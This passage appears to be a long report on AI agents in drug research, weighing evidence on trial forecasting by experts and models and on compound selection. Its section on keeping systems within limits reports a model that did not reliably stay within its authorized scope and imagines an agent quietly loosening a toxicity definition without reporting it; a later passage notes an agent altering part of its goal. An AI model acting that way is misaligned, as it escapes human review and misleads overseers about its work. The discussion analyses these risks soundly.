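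Even an independent match would show only that the system had an idea that a company's experts also found promising, and such experts see promise in most drugs that later fail in phase 2. A single match is also weak evidence unless we know how many of the system's other proposals no company would pursue. A stronger test would have the system and a group of experts each choose ten targets, and a laboratory investigate all twenty without knowing who chose which.

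In the third demonstration, the system tried to explain why a terminated trial of vixarelimab, a drug for ulcerative colitis, had failed. It suggested that other signals in the body might have made up for the one the drug blocked, and proposed using a biomarker to select patients who were more likely to benefit. The explanation may be right, but it is easier to find a plausible explanation for a failure than to predict one. Stanford describes all the system's analyses as hypotheses that need further testing.

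### What people kept

People kept the decisions at the beginning and end of the Virtual Biotech's work. They posed the question, agreed on its scope, and remained responsible for deciding which results deserved a laboratory test. The system had no authority to start a trial. Business Today reports that the team now plans to test some of the system's other targets in laboratories.

Between those points, the agents chose which evidence to gather and how to weigh conflicting evidence. This is the kind of judgment that Tummino, the Nimbus research head, wants scientists to keep. A user who reads only the final report may never learn that the chief scientific officer agent dismissed a worrying mouse study. The website stresses traceable evidence, which would let a user look for such cases, but doing so takes time that the system is supposed to save.

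Zou and his colleagues had already tried a similar arrangement in the Virtual Lab, which they used to design nanobodies (small proteins that work like antibodies) against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly* describes how the lead agent assembled a team of specialists, while another agent criticized their ideas. The agents built a computational design process within days and produced 92 nanobody designs. Biohub scientist John Pak's laboratory tested the nanobodies and found that two bound to the spike protein of recent variants.

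This is better evidence than the B7-H3 match, because the agents made their designs before the laboratory tests, and every design could have failed. It is still a small result, since binding to a protein is a very early step toward a treatment. No human team designed nanobodies for comparison, so it is hard to say whether two out of 92 is good.

Human researchers contributed only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions. The editorial *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* explains that they deliberately kept their involvement low. But word count is a poor measure of authority, because a six-word instruction like "Design nanobodies against the new variants" determines what the whole project is about. People also performed the laboratory experiments that showed which designs worked.

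The project also shows that testing becomes the bottleneck when ideas are easy to generate. Pak told CZ Biohub that the Virtual Lab had given his team more work because they had more ideas to test. If a laboratory can test 100 proteins a month and a system designs 10,000, choosing which 100 to test matters more than before. The laboratory could leave that choice to the system too, but only if it has reason to think the system chooses well.

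In an interview in *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (Armitage, 2026), Zou says that an AI agent is now the lead researcher on some projects, meaning that it does more of the work than the human scientist. But he adds that agents make mistakes, that experts need to verify their discoveries, and that the findings need testing in a real laboratory.

### Who decides in AI laboratories

Companies that build AI have more reason than most to let it do research. Their experiments run on computers, results often arrive within hours, and a program can check many of them. *AutoResearch AI* concludes that high autonomy is more credible in such fields than in medicine, where results take years and someone has to answer for any harm. If people still make most of the important decisions in AI research, drug companies probably can't safely hand such decisions to AI.

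OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities." More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

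Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work. The figure was for August, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for work that Claude does under human supervision, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude had the final say on a quarter of the company's research decisions. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

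The most detailed figures come from *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the team developed its own AI model. The team collected 769 task records from 56 participants and asked who had proposed each option and who had made the final choice. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope, 85.5% of decisions about methods, and 81.9% of decisions about what counted as an acceptable result. Yet AI had proposed the method 64.6% of the time. The most common arrangement for methods, at 55.4%, was for AI to propose and a person to select.

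These results fit the distinction between authority and influence. The researchers kept the right to choose, while AI increasingly determined their options. They were also still needed when something went wrong. In 76% of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, work resumed only after a person helped, usually by supplying missing context or diagnosing the problem. Agents recovered on their own in 23%.

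The survey has limits. The developers were studying themselves, and they don't report a response rate or publish the questionnaire. Participants had to remember who made each decision, and researchers may be inclined to credit themselves. A "human final choice" could mean an hour of careful comparison or a quick click on the only option offered. During four weeks of the project, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that each human decision now rests on more work than one person can closely inspect.

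OpenAI, Anthropic and the Atria Dawn team were all reporting on their own work with models they develop. They might exaggerate AI's contribution to promote those models, or exaggerate human control to reassure the public. Still, none of them claims to have handed the choice of research goals to AI.

In an outside check, Kirgis and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

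Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the original authors may have judged the agents' work partly by how closely it resembled their own. Newer models might also do better. But the study directly tests the fourth position, because the agents received a question and had to find their own path to an answer. Engineering was no longer the bottleneck, yet the agents still didn't produce research that the experts would accept. If this is typical, people could save time by checking a project's direction before the agents build everything on a poor choice.

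### Keeping the system within its limits

Giving a system a goal and a set of limits works only if the system stays within those limits. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Supporters can reply that a laboratory can enforce limits without relying on the system's obedience. For example, if it gives the system an account containing only $50,000 for compounds, the system can't spend more than that even if it ignores its instructions. King's design for an AI scientist similarly includes a separate component that controls safety and permissions, and Yang and colleagues would keep such controls out of the system's reach.

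Some limits are hard to enforce this way. A laboratory can block an unauthorized purchase, but no spending limit will stop a system from loosening its definition of "toxic" without reporting it because too few compounds meet the strict one. Someone has to read the analysis to catch the change, which brings back some of the human review that full automation was meant to remove.

People can also weaken the limits. Guo and colleagues report that many of their researchers ran coding agents in modes that skip permission requests, so that long runs wouldn't stall waiting for an answer. "Convenience, rather than any deliberate allocation of authority" set the boundary in practice. This example of the approval bottleneck suggests that a company that requires too many approvals may end up with fewer decisions that people actually review.

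The harm a breach can do depends on what the system has access to. King points out that a false statement from an AI system is undesirable, but a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. A company could reasonably let a system run an entire computational project on an isolated computer, where the worst likely outcome is a useless report, but require a person's approval before the same system orders a chemical or starts a robot.

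## Evidence on who predicts clinical trial results better

Before a company gives a committee's decisions to a model, it should know whether the model forecasts better than the committee. Clinical trials are a good way to test this because researchers set a trial's main goal, its primary endpoint, in advance, and the trial eventually meets it or misses it. Anyone can collect forecasts while a trial is running and later score them against the result.

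### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually use the Brier score to measure the accuracy of forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose a doctor gives one trial a 70% chance of success and another a 40% chance, and the first succeeds while the second fails. The squared gaps are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, so the doctor scores 0.125. Someone who says 50% for both trials scores 0.25. Someone who says 95% for both scores 0.45, almost entirely because the second trial failed.

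Giving every trial a 50% chance of success takes no knowledge and earns a Brier score of 0.25, so a forecaster should score lower than that. A harder benchmark is to give every trial the base rate. If a share b of trials succeed, this scores b(1 − b). For phase 2 programs, of which 28% pass, that is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. If only 10% succeeded, it would be 0.09. A score of 0.15 would therefore beat the base rate in the first group but not in the second, so it is risky to compare scores from different sets of trials.

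Forecasters can err in calibration or in discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 30% of the trials given a 30% chance of success do succeed. A forecaster discriminates well if the trials that succeed get higher probabilities than the ones that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

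Poor discrimination is much harder to correct than poor calibration. If 28% of phase 2 programs pass, a forecaster who says 28% for every program is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which programs will pass. Another forecaster, who says 90% for every program that will pass and 80% for every one that will fail, discriminates perfectly but is so badly calibrated that their Brier score is 0.46. A company with a decision threshold of 30% would advance every program on the second forecaster's advice, but after seeing a few dozen results it could correct the numbers and have very accurate forecasts.

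### What experts can foresee

In a study published in 2020, 137 oncologists each forecast the results of five ongoing randomized trials in their own specialties. On average they gave the trials a 34% chance of success, fairly close to the 40% that succeeded. But they could hardly tell which trials would succeed, with an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Their mean Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.29. Random probabilities would have scored 0.33, and a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A very simple algorithm based on base rates scored 0.19 on the same trials.

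Pooling the forecasts helped, as it usually does with squared errors. If two doctors give a trial that later fails chances of 20% and 60%, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. Their average forecast of 40% has a squared error of 0.16. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging removes the error due to disagreement but leaves any error the doctors share. The oncologists' pooled forecasts had an average squared error of 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% for every trial, and still didn't separate successful trials from failed ones. There were few trials, so the confidence interval for the pooled score is wide, from 0.16 to 0.36.

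Pooling was no more successful in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020), in which 71 neurology experts forecast how patients would do in the treatment and placebo groups of three major trials, in stroke, multiple sclerosis and ALS. The researchers scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score for ordered outcomes, so the numbers can't be compared with 0.25. On the stroke trial, the pooled forecast scored 0.340, much worse than the 0.185 for a noncommittal forecast. On the other two trials, it was about as good as the noncommittal one. The experts also gave ranges that should have contained the true result 95% of the time, but only 44% of the experts gave ranges that contained it. Investigators working on the trials were about as accurate as outsiders, so a personal stake doesn't seem to explain the errors.

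Even the people leading a clinical trial may predict its result poorly. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials and received 740 replies. Only 104 of those trials had reported a main result by the time of the analysis. The leaders of these 104 trials had given them a 60% chance of success on average, but 43% succeeded. Their Brier score was 0.25, no better than if they had forecast 50% for every trial.

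But these investigators' forecasts had an AUC of 0.76, so unlike the oncologists, they had a real sense of which trials would succeed. They mainly put the odds too high. More than a fifth of them gave their trial at least a 90% chance of success. Researchers commonly design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, so even an investigator who is certain that the drug works should rarely go above 80%. A committee that knew its project leaders' past forecasts could correct for this optimism and still use their judgment about which trials are more likely to succeed.

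The investigators were far worse at predicting practical matters. They gave trials a 79% chance of enrolling enough patients and a 72% chance of finishing on schedule, but only 43% enrolled enough and only 13% finished on time. Their schedule forecasts had a Brier score of 0.52, worse than the 0.14 they would have scored by applying the historical rate of on-time completion to every trial. These errors also matter for go/no-go decisions because a late trial costs more and uses up patent life.

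Benjamin and colleagues urge caution in generalizing from these results. Only one in six investigators replied, and those who did were not paid for accuracy. Some may have felt obliged to sound confident. Of the 104 trials, 78% had no commercial sponsor, so the results apply more to university researchers than to a drug company's development committee.

The best evidence for expert skill comes from a randomized test of training. For *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) recruited 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukemia and lymphoma. Half first practiced on five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Together, the two groups then made 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials still in progress. The training made no clear difference, with a Brier score of 0.21 for the trained group and 0.22 for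 the others. But both groups clearly beat a constant forecast of 50% and were well calibrated, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.70.

A constant forecast of 50% is an easy benchmark to beat. If 30% of the trials had succeeded, forecasting 30% for every trial would also have scored 0.21. A constant forecast can't separate successes from failures, though, so the AUCs are better evidence that the specialists knew something. Five results is very little feedback by Kahneman and Klein's standards, so the failure of the training doesn't show that experts can't learn to forecast.

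It isn't clear why these specialists could tell trials with different outcomes apart when the earlier oncologists could not. Their trials may have been easier to predict. A company can't assume that its own experts belong to the better group, but it can keep their forecasts and compare them with the results.

### Models that learn from past trials

Model builders have had much more data to work with. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Andrew Lo's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained in 2019 on more than 6,000 drugs and close to 20,000 trials. The model's AUC was 0.78 for predicting whether a drug in phase 2 would win approval and 0.81 for a drug in phase 3. Many database entries were incomplete, so the group estimated the missing values statistically. Other researchers often discard such entries, which can distort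 the results because companies are selective about what they report, according to MIT Sloan, Lo's business school.

These AUCs are higher than the oncologists' 0.52, but the model had an easier task. Its most useful inputs included the trial's outcome, how many patients had enrolled, and how long the trial had lasted. It was forecasting approval after the trial results were known, as a company does when it decides whether to start phase 3, whereas the oncologists had to forecast the results.

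Novartis then held an internal contest to improve on the MIT model. More than 300 employees in over 50 teams submitted about 3,000 models. The teams trained their models on 4,903 drug-disease pairs whose outcomes companies or regulators had decided before 2016. The organizers tested the models on 1,998 pairs decided later, of which 186 had been approved. The top two teams' models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84, and no other team beat the MIT method's 0.78 on the same pairs.

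The winners were mostly biostatisticians who knew clinical trials well, and they used that knowledge to decide which data to discard and which new variables to create. One variable they created compared each trial's enrollment with the average for its disease, and it was among the strongest predictors of approval. This suggests that experts can contribute in a way other than voting on projects, by choosing a model's variables and letting it estimate how much each one matters.

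However, some of the winners' methods would be less useful in a real decision. They scaled down their predictions for trials after 2018 to between 0.1% and 10%, because a drug was unlikely to win approval within two years of finishing phase 2. This makes sense for a dataset that contains only projects settled by early 2019, because the most recent ones are mostly quick failures. But a company deciding whether to start phase 3 wants to know if the drug will ever win approval, and a recent trial date isn't evidence that it won't.

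The winning model's inputs also included whether the drug had an official generic name. Companies presumably seek such a name for drugs they expect to keep developing, so this input may partly reflect the companies' judgment. If so, the model would do worse on projects that nobody had yet formed an opinion about.

According to Siah and colleagues, companies typically start from the historical approval rate for a drug's phase and disease area, then adjust it in unstructured discussions. A model can improve on the historical rate without much data. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) describes neuroscience trial forecasts from BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, trained only on registry entries and trial outcomes. Its average AUC was 0.74. It beat the industry's benchmark rates on 70% of the test trials, and its mean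 Brier score was 39.9% lower. These results don't show whether it would beat the rates after a committee had adjusted them.

Companies that sell forecasts or AI-designed drugs also report their own results. About 72% of phase 2 programs fail, so always predicting failure would be right 72% of the time on an ordinary set of them. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to develop drugs, has reported an AUC of 0.88 for its inClinico model and 79% accuracy on forecasts it published. BioinvestGPT, the start-up that forecast the failure of Novartis's del-desiran, reports five correct forecasts out of six. If those were ordinary phase 2 programs, always predicting failure would do at least that well 46% of the time. The company also chose which six to present, which further weakens the evidence.

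### When the answer is already online

A model can also appear to forecast something it has already seen, which is one of the doubts about the Virtual Biotech's B7-H3 proposal. A language model's training text may include a press release, conference abstract or investor report that gives a clinical trial's result. Suppose a model has no forecasting ability but has memorized the results of 30% of the trials in a test of yes-or-no questions. It will get those right and about half of the rest by guessing, for a score of about 65%. A model that searches the web can find the answers even if they weren't in its training text.

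Checking the official registry isn't enough to ensure that a trial's results are still unknown, because registries may lag years behind the first public mention of a result. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California San Diego and the publisher Elsevier, presents a forecasting contest that tries to solve this problem. Entrants must submit predictions before a three-month window opens, and the organizers score only trials whose first results appear during that window. Entrants may use any method and any data, since none of those results should be public at the deadline.

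To make sure, the organizers put every trial through a series of searches:

1. A quick web search removes trials that have no reported results anywhere. This typically cuts a pool of more than 10,000 trials to about 2,000.
2. Two language models search for results dated before the cutoff. If either finds any, the organizers drop the trial.
3. The same models search for results after the cutoff, since a trial without any can't be scored.
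4. A separate web search and a search of four research databases look again for early results. Another language model checks whether each document concerns the same trial and reports an outcome.

The researchers tested this procedure by hand on 50 trials, spending two to four hours on each. They found no early results for 49. They dropped the other because a LinkedIn post from 2024 included a blurry photograph of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results. A search of Embase, Elsevier's database of medical literature, found no early results for any trial in the two sets used to test models.

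Wang and colleagues also checked a model's scores for signs of leaked results. When asked whether trials that first reported after January 2025 had met their endpoints, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, scored 80% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78%. On trials that first reported after August 2025, both scored 58%. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.5's training data may have included some of the earlier results. That is possible, but GPT-5's score fell nearly as far, and the researchers don't list it as contaminated. The later questions were probably harder, and leaked results may explain only a small part of the drop.

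### Scores on the Summer 2025 trials

The later set, Summer 2025, contains 857 questions on 240 trials. About three quarters are "superiority" questions, which ask whether the treatment did significantly better than the comparison on a particular measure. Most of the rest ask whether the trial met an endpoint. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so someone who always answers "no" gets 50%, however many trials fail.

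| Method | Superiority questions | Endpoint questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with results of similar trials | 74.1% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini with web search | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 alone | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Small neural network | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| Random forest (a combination of decision trees) | 61.6% | 66.5% |

The best language-model set-ups scored about 74% on superiority questions. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, came within about a point, though it used a language model to convert each trial's text into numbers. On endpoint questions, a small neural network scored highest at about 68%, five points above the best language-model set-up. That gap could be luck, because there are only about 150 endpoint questions, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points.

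The results on the earlier trials are another reason for caution. Logistic regression scored 59% on superiority questions, compared with 71% for GPT-5, which also beat the small neural network on endpoint questions. No method was best throughout. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that trial results are partly predictable, but they give little reason to trust one kind of model over another.

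Giving the language models a list of about 15 similar completed trials usually helped a little, but the models often missed small differences that mattered. One model, asked about a trial called MIRACLE, found a comparable trial called MARVEL but missed that MIRACLE was enrolling exactly the patients MARVEL had excluded, which a disease specialist might well catch.

Web search lowered o3-mini's scores on the earlier trials and raised them on the later ones. For one later trial, the search found a patient's blog about a similar trial. Searching cost over $1,000 in computing charges, so the researchers tested it with only one of the three commercial models.

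These language models all date from 2025, and newer ones may forecast better. CT Open's first live contest took predictions until May 31, 2026, with a leaderboard due in September. *DeepImagine* (2026), by some of the same researchers, proposes a different way to use language models. The model starts from a past trial with a known result and changes one feature at a time until the trial matches the new one. It might first estimate how the result would have differed with older patients, then with a higher dose, carrying each answer into the next step. This approach could address the MIRACLE mistake, because the model estimates the effect of each difference separately. But an error in an early step would carry through to the final forecast.

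Language models have quickly become better at forecasting outside clinical trials. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on general topics. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question on its scale. About a year later they trailed by 1.25, a gap too small to show that the professionals were better. Forecasting elections or prices may not require the same knowledge as forecasting drug trials, but the improvement is large enough that scores from 2025 shouldn't settle whether models can forecast trials.

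### People and models on the same trials

The oncologists, the Novartis models and the CT Open models answered different questions about different trials. The cancer specialists' Brier score of 0.22 and Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy of 74% don't show which is better, because a Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities and balanced accuracy measures the accuracy of yes-or-no answers. Either group might also have had easier trials.

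One public comparison covered human and AI forecasts of the same trials. BioSpace's *Man vs. Machine* reports on an event where Diviner, which sells human forecasts, and Molecular Health, which sells AI forecasts, discussed their predictions for ten recent trials. Neither company foresaw that eight of the ten would meet their main goals, and the AI was more pessimistic than the human forecasters. A manager at Molecular Health said this was because many of the trials belonged to small companies, which its algorithm associates with failure. Neither company published an accuracy score, and ten trials would be too few to show which method predicts better. The eight successes also gave the more optimistic forecaster an advantage that it wouldn't have on ordinary trials.

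The event also showed that the measure of success used to score a model can differ from people's judgment of success. Molecular Health had given zuranolone, a drug for depression, a 39% chance of success, but the trial met its goal of reducing symptoms at day 15. Diviner's experts thought the result looked like a fluke because the benefit was more moderate before and after that day. Investors also reacted badly. Scoring a model only on whether the trial met its endpoint would have penalized it for a low forecast, even though many people still doubted the drug after the trial.

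A proper comparison would score experts and a model on the same trials, with the same information. If their Brier scores differed by 0.03 on average, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.2 across trials, researchers would need about 350 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the average difference. A company that starts ten phase 2 trials a year would take decades to collect that many, but several companies could do it much sooner by pooling their trials.

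Comparing human experts with models would be inexpensive. *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) compared human forecasters with a model on COVID-19 trials. The US National Science Foundation's grant for the project was $200,000, according to Pandemic PACT's funding record, *RAPID*. That is about 1% of the average cost of a phase 2 trial. CT Open would also be a convenient setting because it accepts predictions made by any method, so a panel of doctors could enter alongside the models.

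### From trial forecasts to project choices

The better forecaster of trial results, even by a clear margin, might not be better at choosing which compound to take forward. A model can distinguish successes from failures well across the whole industry but not at all within one company's shortlist. Suppose two diseases have equal numbers of trials, and half the trials succeed for one disease but a tenth for the other. A model that predicts success from the disease alone has an AUC of 0.74, but it gives two drugs for the same disease the same probability, so it can't help a committee choose between them.

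Real models use more information than the disease alone, but much of it describes the trial rather than the drug. Wang and colleagues scrambled one kind of information at a time to see which mattered most to two of their statistical models. Performance fell most when they scrambled the descriptions of the endpoint, the comparison group, the disease, and the patients who could enroll. Such a model would have little basis for distinguishing between two compounds for the same target tested in identical trials. It could still help a company design a better trial or decide whether any drug for that disease is worth the money.

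Choosing a clinical candidate also depends on laboratory and animal evidence. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that giving language models this kind of evidence consistently made their forecasts worse. Human experts also struggle to judge it. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers asked experts to forecast whether repeat experiments would confirm five published laboratory findings about cancer. None of the repeats succeeded, and the experts' average Brier score was 0.40. When they forecast whether the repeats would find a statistically significant effect, their average score was 0.55, more than twice the score for always saying 50%. Five failures out of five is an extreme sample, and any optimistic forecaster would have scored badly on it, but teams rely on findings like these when they choose a target or a candidate.

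Companies also hold information that outside forecasters never see. The MIT and Novartis models use databases compiled from public sources, and CT Open's models mostly use what a sponsor has posted in a registry. A development committee may know that patients in phase 1 had unexpectedly low levels of the drug in their blood, or that a biomarker barely changed. This could make the committee much better at forecasting than the oncologists, who had to judge other people's trials. It could just as well help a model trained on the company's own files. The principal investigators had inside knowledge of their trials and still scored 0.25, so private information doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

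The public evidence supports starting every discussion from a base rate and correcting project leaders' predictions for optimism. To justify letting a model overrule its committee, a company would need to compare the accuracy of both on its own projects, with both having access to its private data.

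## Evidence on who chooses compounds, experiments and research questions better

A laboratory can often test a compound within days, so it can compare people's and models' choices of compounds much sooner than their choices of clinical trials. Experiments usually take longer to score, and scientists may argue for decades about whether a research question was worth asking.

### Compounds that people and programs picked

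One large comparison comes from a search for molecules that block AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics. The researchers used docking, in which a program fits a model of each molecule into a protein's binding site and scores the fit. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports that they docked 1.7 billion molecules and tested 1,521 in the laboratory. An earlier screen of 99 million molecules led to laboratory tests of only 44. For all but 11 of the 1,521 compounds, the data record whether each was selected manually, automatically or by a mixture of the two.

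Müller, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *El Agente Fármaco*, reanalyzed the results as a test case for an AI agent they had built. They counted a compound as a hit if the laboratory had measured how strongly it inhibited the enzyme. Of the 174 manual picks, 45 were hits (25.9%), compared with 149 of the 776 automatic picks (19.2%) and 104 of the 560 mixed ones (18.6%). The manual hits also tended to be stronger inhibitors. Their median inhibition constant (lower is stronger) was 61 micromolar, compared with 173 for the automatic hits and 139 for the mixed ones.

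The three groups were not randomized, so the chemists may have had better compounds to choose from. Comparing compounds with similar docking ranks, where rank 1 is the best score, is one way to check this.

| Docking rank | Manual picks | Automatic picks | Mixed picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 23 of 47 (49%) | 98 of 258 (38%) | 55 of 145 (38%) |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 21 of 81 (26%) | 45 of 253 (18%) | 44 of 290 (15%) |
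| Worse than 100,000 | 1 of 46 (2%) | 6 of 265 (2%) | 5 of 125 (4%) |

The manual picks did better in the first two rows, so their advantage doesn't come from having more compounds near the top of the list. If the automatic picks had been spread across the three rows in the same proportions as the manual ones, their hit rate would still have been about 19%. But the compounds within each row may have differed in other ways, such as their chemical structure. The overall gap of seven percentage points is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 14 points. And the mixed picks did no better than the automatic ones, which is odd if human judgment helped.

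The docking program made a much bigger difference than the chemists did. Of 75 compounds from its top 1,000, 37 were hits, compared with 1 of 80 ranked below 100 millionth. No chemist could have looked through 1.7 billion molecules, so the program's ranking mattered a great deal whoever made the final picks. The results are modest evidence that chemists add something when they choose from a model's shortlist, but they don't show how well chemists would choose without one.

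A laboratory that only wanted hits might not need the chemists' picks. When Müller and colleagues asked their agent to choose 50 compounds for follow-up, it chose the 50 best-ranked compounds among those tested, and 26 (52%) were hits. The test was not blind, because the agent had already analyzed the results in the same conversation, although its selection rule used only the ranks. Chemists may also have chosen some of those 50 for testing. Laboratories often want more than hits, such as a variety of structures in case one family turns out to be toxic.

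### An agent that designs the screen

A search for new antibiotics had the opposite result. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MolRSI*, describe an agent that designs the whole screening process. It chooses the predictive models, decides how to train them, and sets up the steps that turn their predictions into a list of compounds to test. It also keeps a record of what worked on earlier problems. Before the antibiotic search, it had practiced on 25 other tasks in predicting the properties of molecules.

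The agent looked for compounds that stop the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing, do little damage to human cells, and differ from known antibiotics. Of the 107 compounds it selected, 17 (15.9%) worked at the chosen concentration or below. An earlier process that members of the same team designed themselves produced 21 hits (8.7%) from 241 compounds by the same standard.

Both searches used the same training data and library of about 12.1 million compounds, so the data and the library don't explain the difference. The models and selection steps differed. The experts combined neural networks that predicted antibacterial activity with others that predicted toxicity, filtered out undesirable structures, and looked for chemical substructures associated with activity. The agent tuned its own predictors, applied similar filters, and took high-scoring compounds from many different structural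 clusters. It also had access to 110 models, methods and tools, some of which may not have existed when the experts did their work.

This gap is about as uncertain as the one for AmpC, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 15 points. The two searches differed in who designed the process, but models ranked the compounds in both, so the gap doesn't compare chemists with a machine. People still decided that the drug should be new, effective and safe, and they chose the concentration that counted as success.

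Zhang and colleagues also compared the two activity predictors on 271 compounds that the earlier study had tested. The agent's predictor had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.59 for the experts'. That comparison probably favors the agent, because the earlier process had presumably selected many of those compounds for their high scores from the experts' predictor. When nearly all the scores are high, they do little to distinguish active compounds from inactive ones. The hit rates don't have this problem, since each process chose its own compounds.

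A hit is also far from being a usable drug. The agent's strongest compound stopped a drug-resistant strain at 1 microgram per milliliter, but it killed or disabled half the human cells in laboratory dishes at 6.4 to 17.5 micrograms. Whether that margin is wide enough to justify more work depends on how badly doctors need the drug and what else the team could develop, neither of which the hit rate measures.

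### Proposals that look like a chemist's

Many studies of AI agents in chemistry end before anyone makes the proposed compounds. Müller and colleagues compared 34 compounds their agent proposed with 39 that experts had bought for a project on brachyury, a protein involved in a rare bone cancer. The two sets had similar docking scores, and the agent's compounds looked more like typical drugs. But the prompt had told the agent to favor drug-like properties, while the experts had worked under different constraints. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mainly shows that the agent followed its instructions.

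The AmpC exercise shows how such an agent can make a mistake that goes unnoticed. The agent queried another program for molecules resembling the best hits, and the program returned a drug-likeness score for each one. The agent treated this score as a measure of resemblance and used it to rank the molecules. Every number was correct, so a chemist who saw only the final shortlist would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

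Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Bench*, tested whether chemists could tell an agent's proposals from real ones. They replayed nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. In each, they gave their agent, MAGI, a starting compound and four related ones with their measured properties, but withheld the compounds that the companies had gone on to make. MAGI then proposed improvements over five rounds.

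Four chemists then answered 28 questions without knowing where the compounds came from:

- In 12 questions, they saw an agent's proposal beside a similar withheld compound and had to say which one came from the AI.
- In 11, they chose the best candidate for a stated goal from a mixture of proposals and withheld compounds.
- In 5, they judged the agent's reasoning about how a molecule's structure affects its properties.

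The chemists did no better than chance at spotting the AI's proposals, and they showed no preference for the withheld compounds. They found the reasoning plausible but incomplete. The first set of questions produced only 48 answers, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. More importantly, the study didn't show whether the AI's compounds work, because all their properties were predicted and nobody made them.

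Llompart and colleagues found that success by these predicted measures depended mostly on the quality of the predictive models. Projects fell short when the models had to predict the properties of chemistry unlike their training data, which is the problem Tummino expects on novel targets. In one GSK project, the target solubility lay outside the range of the model's training data. The agent substituted a related measure of solubility, and its proposals then improved on that measure. A chemist might sensibly do the same, but the agent had changed part of the goal as well as the choice of compounds. Under the third position's rules for dividing authority, a person would normally have to approve that.

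### How consistently chemists judge compounds

The blinded test treats a chemist's opinion as a standard, but chemists often disagree. In a 2004 study, Michael Lajiness and colleagues had 13 medicinal chemists review about 22,000 compounds that their company was considering buying. They divided the compounds into lists and included in every list the same 250 compounds that a senior chemist had already rejected. The reviewers differed widely over which of these 250 to reject, and individual chemists were not very consistent in their own choices either.

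In a 2023 study by Oh-Hyeon Choung and colleagues, chemists at Novartis saw compounds in pairs and said which they preferred. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32 in two trial rounds. When chemists saw the same pair twice, kappa between their first and second choices was about 0.6. If a chemist is equally likely to prefer either compound in a pair, a kappa of 0.4 means that two chemists agree 70% of the time, and 0.6 means that one chemist repeats a choice 80% of the time.

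Some of the disagreement between chemists may reflect expertise, since one may know more about toxicity and another about manufacturing. Expertise is less likely to explain why a chemist gives different answers to the same question. That inconsistency resembles the random variation that let Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians whose judgments they copied. Choung's team likewise trained a model on the chemists' choices, but only testing compounds can show whether the chemists prefer the right ones.

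If chemists disagree this much, a different team choosing compounds manually in the AmpC study might have done better or worse than 26%. A laboratory should therefore test its own chemists and models, for example in a blind test where each side chooses 50 compounds from the same list.

### Predicting experiments in machine learning

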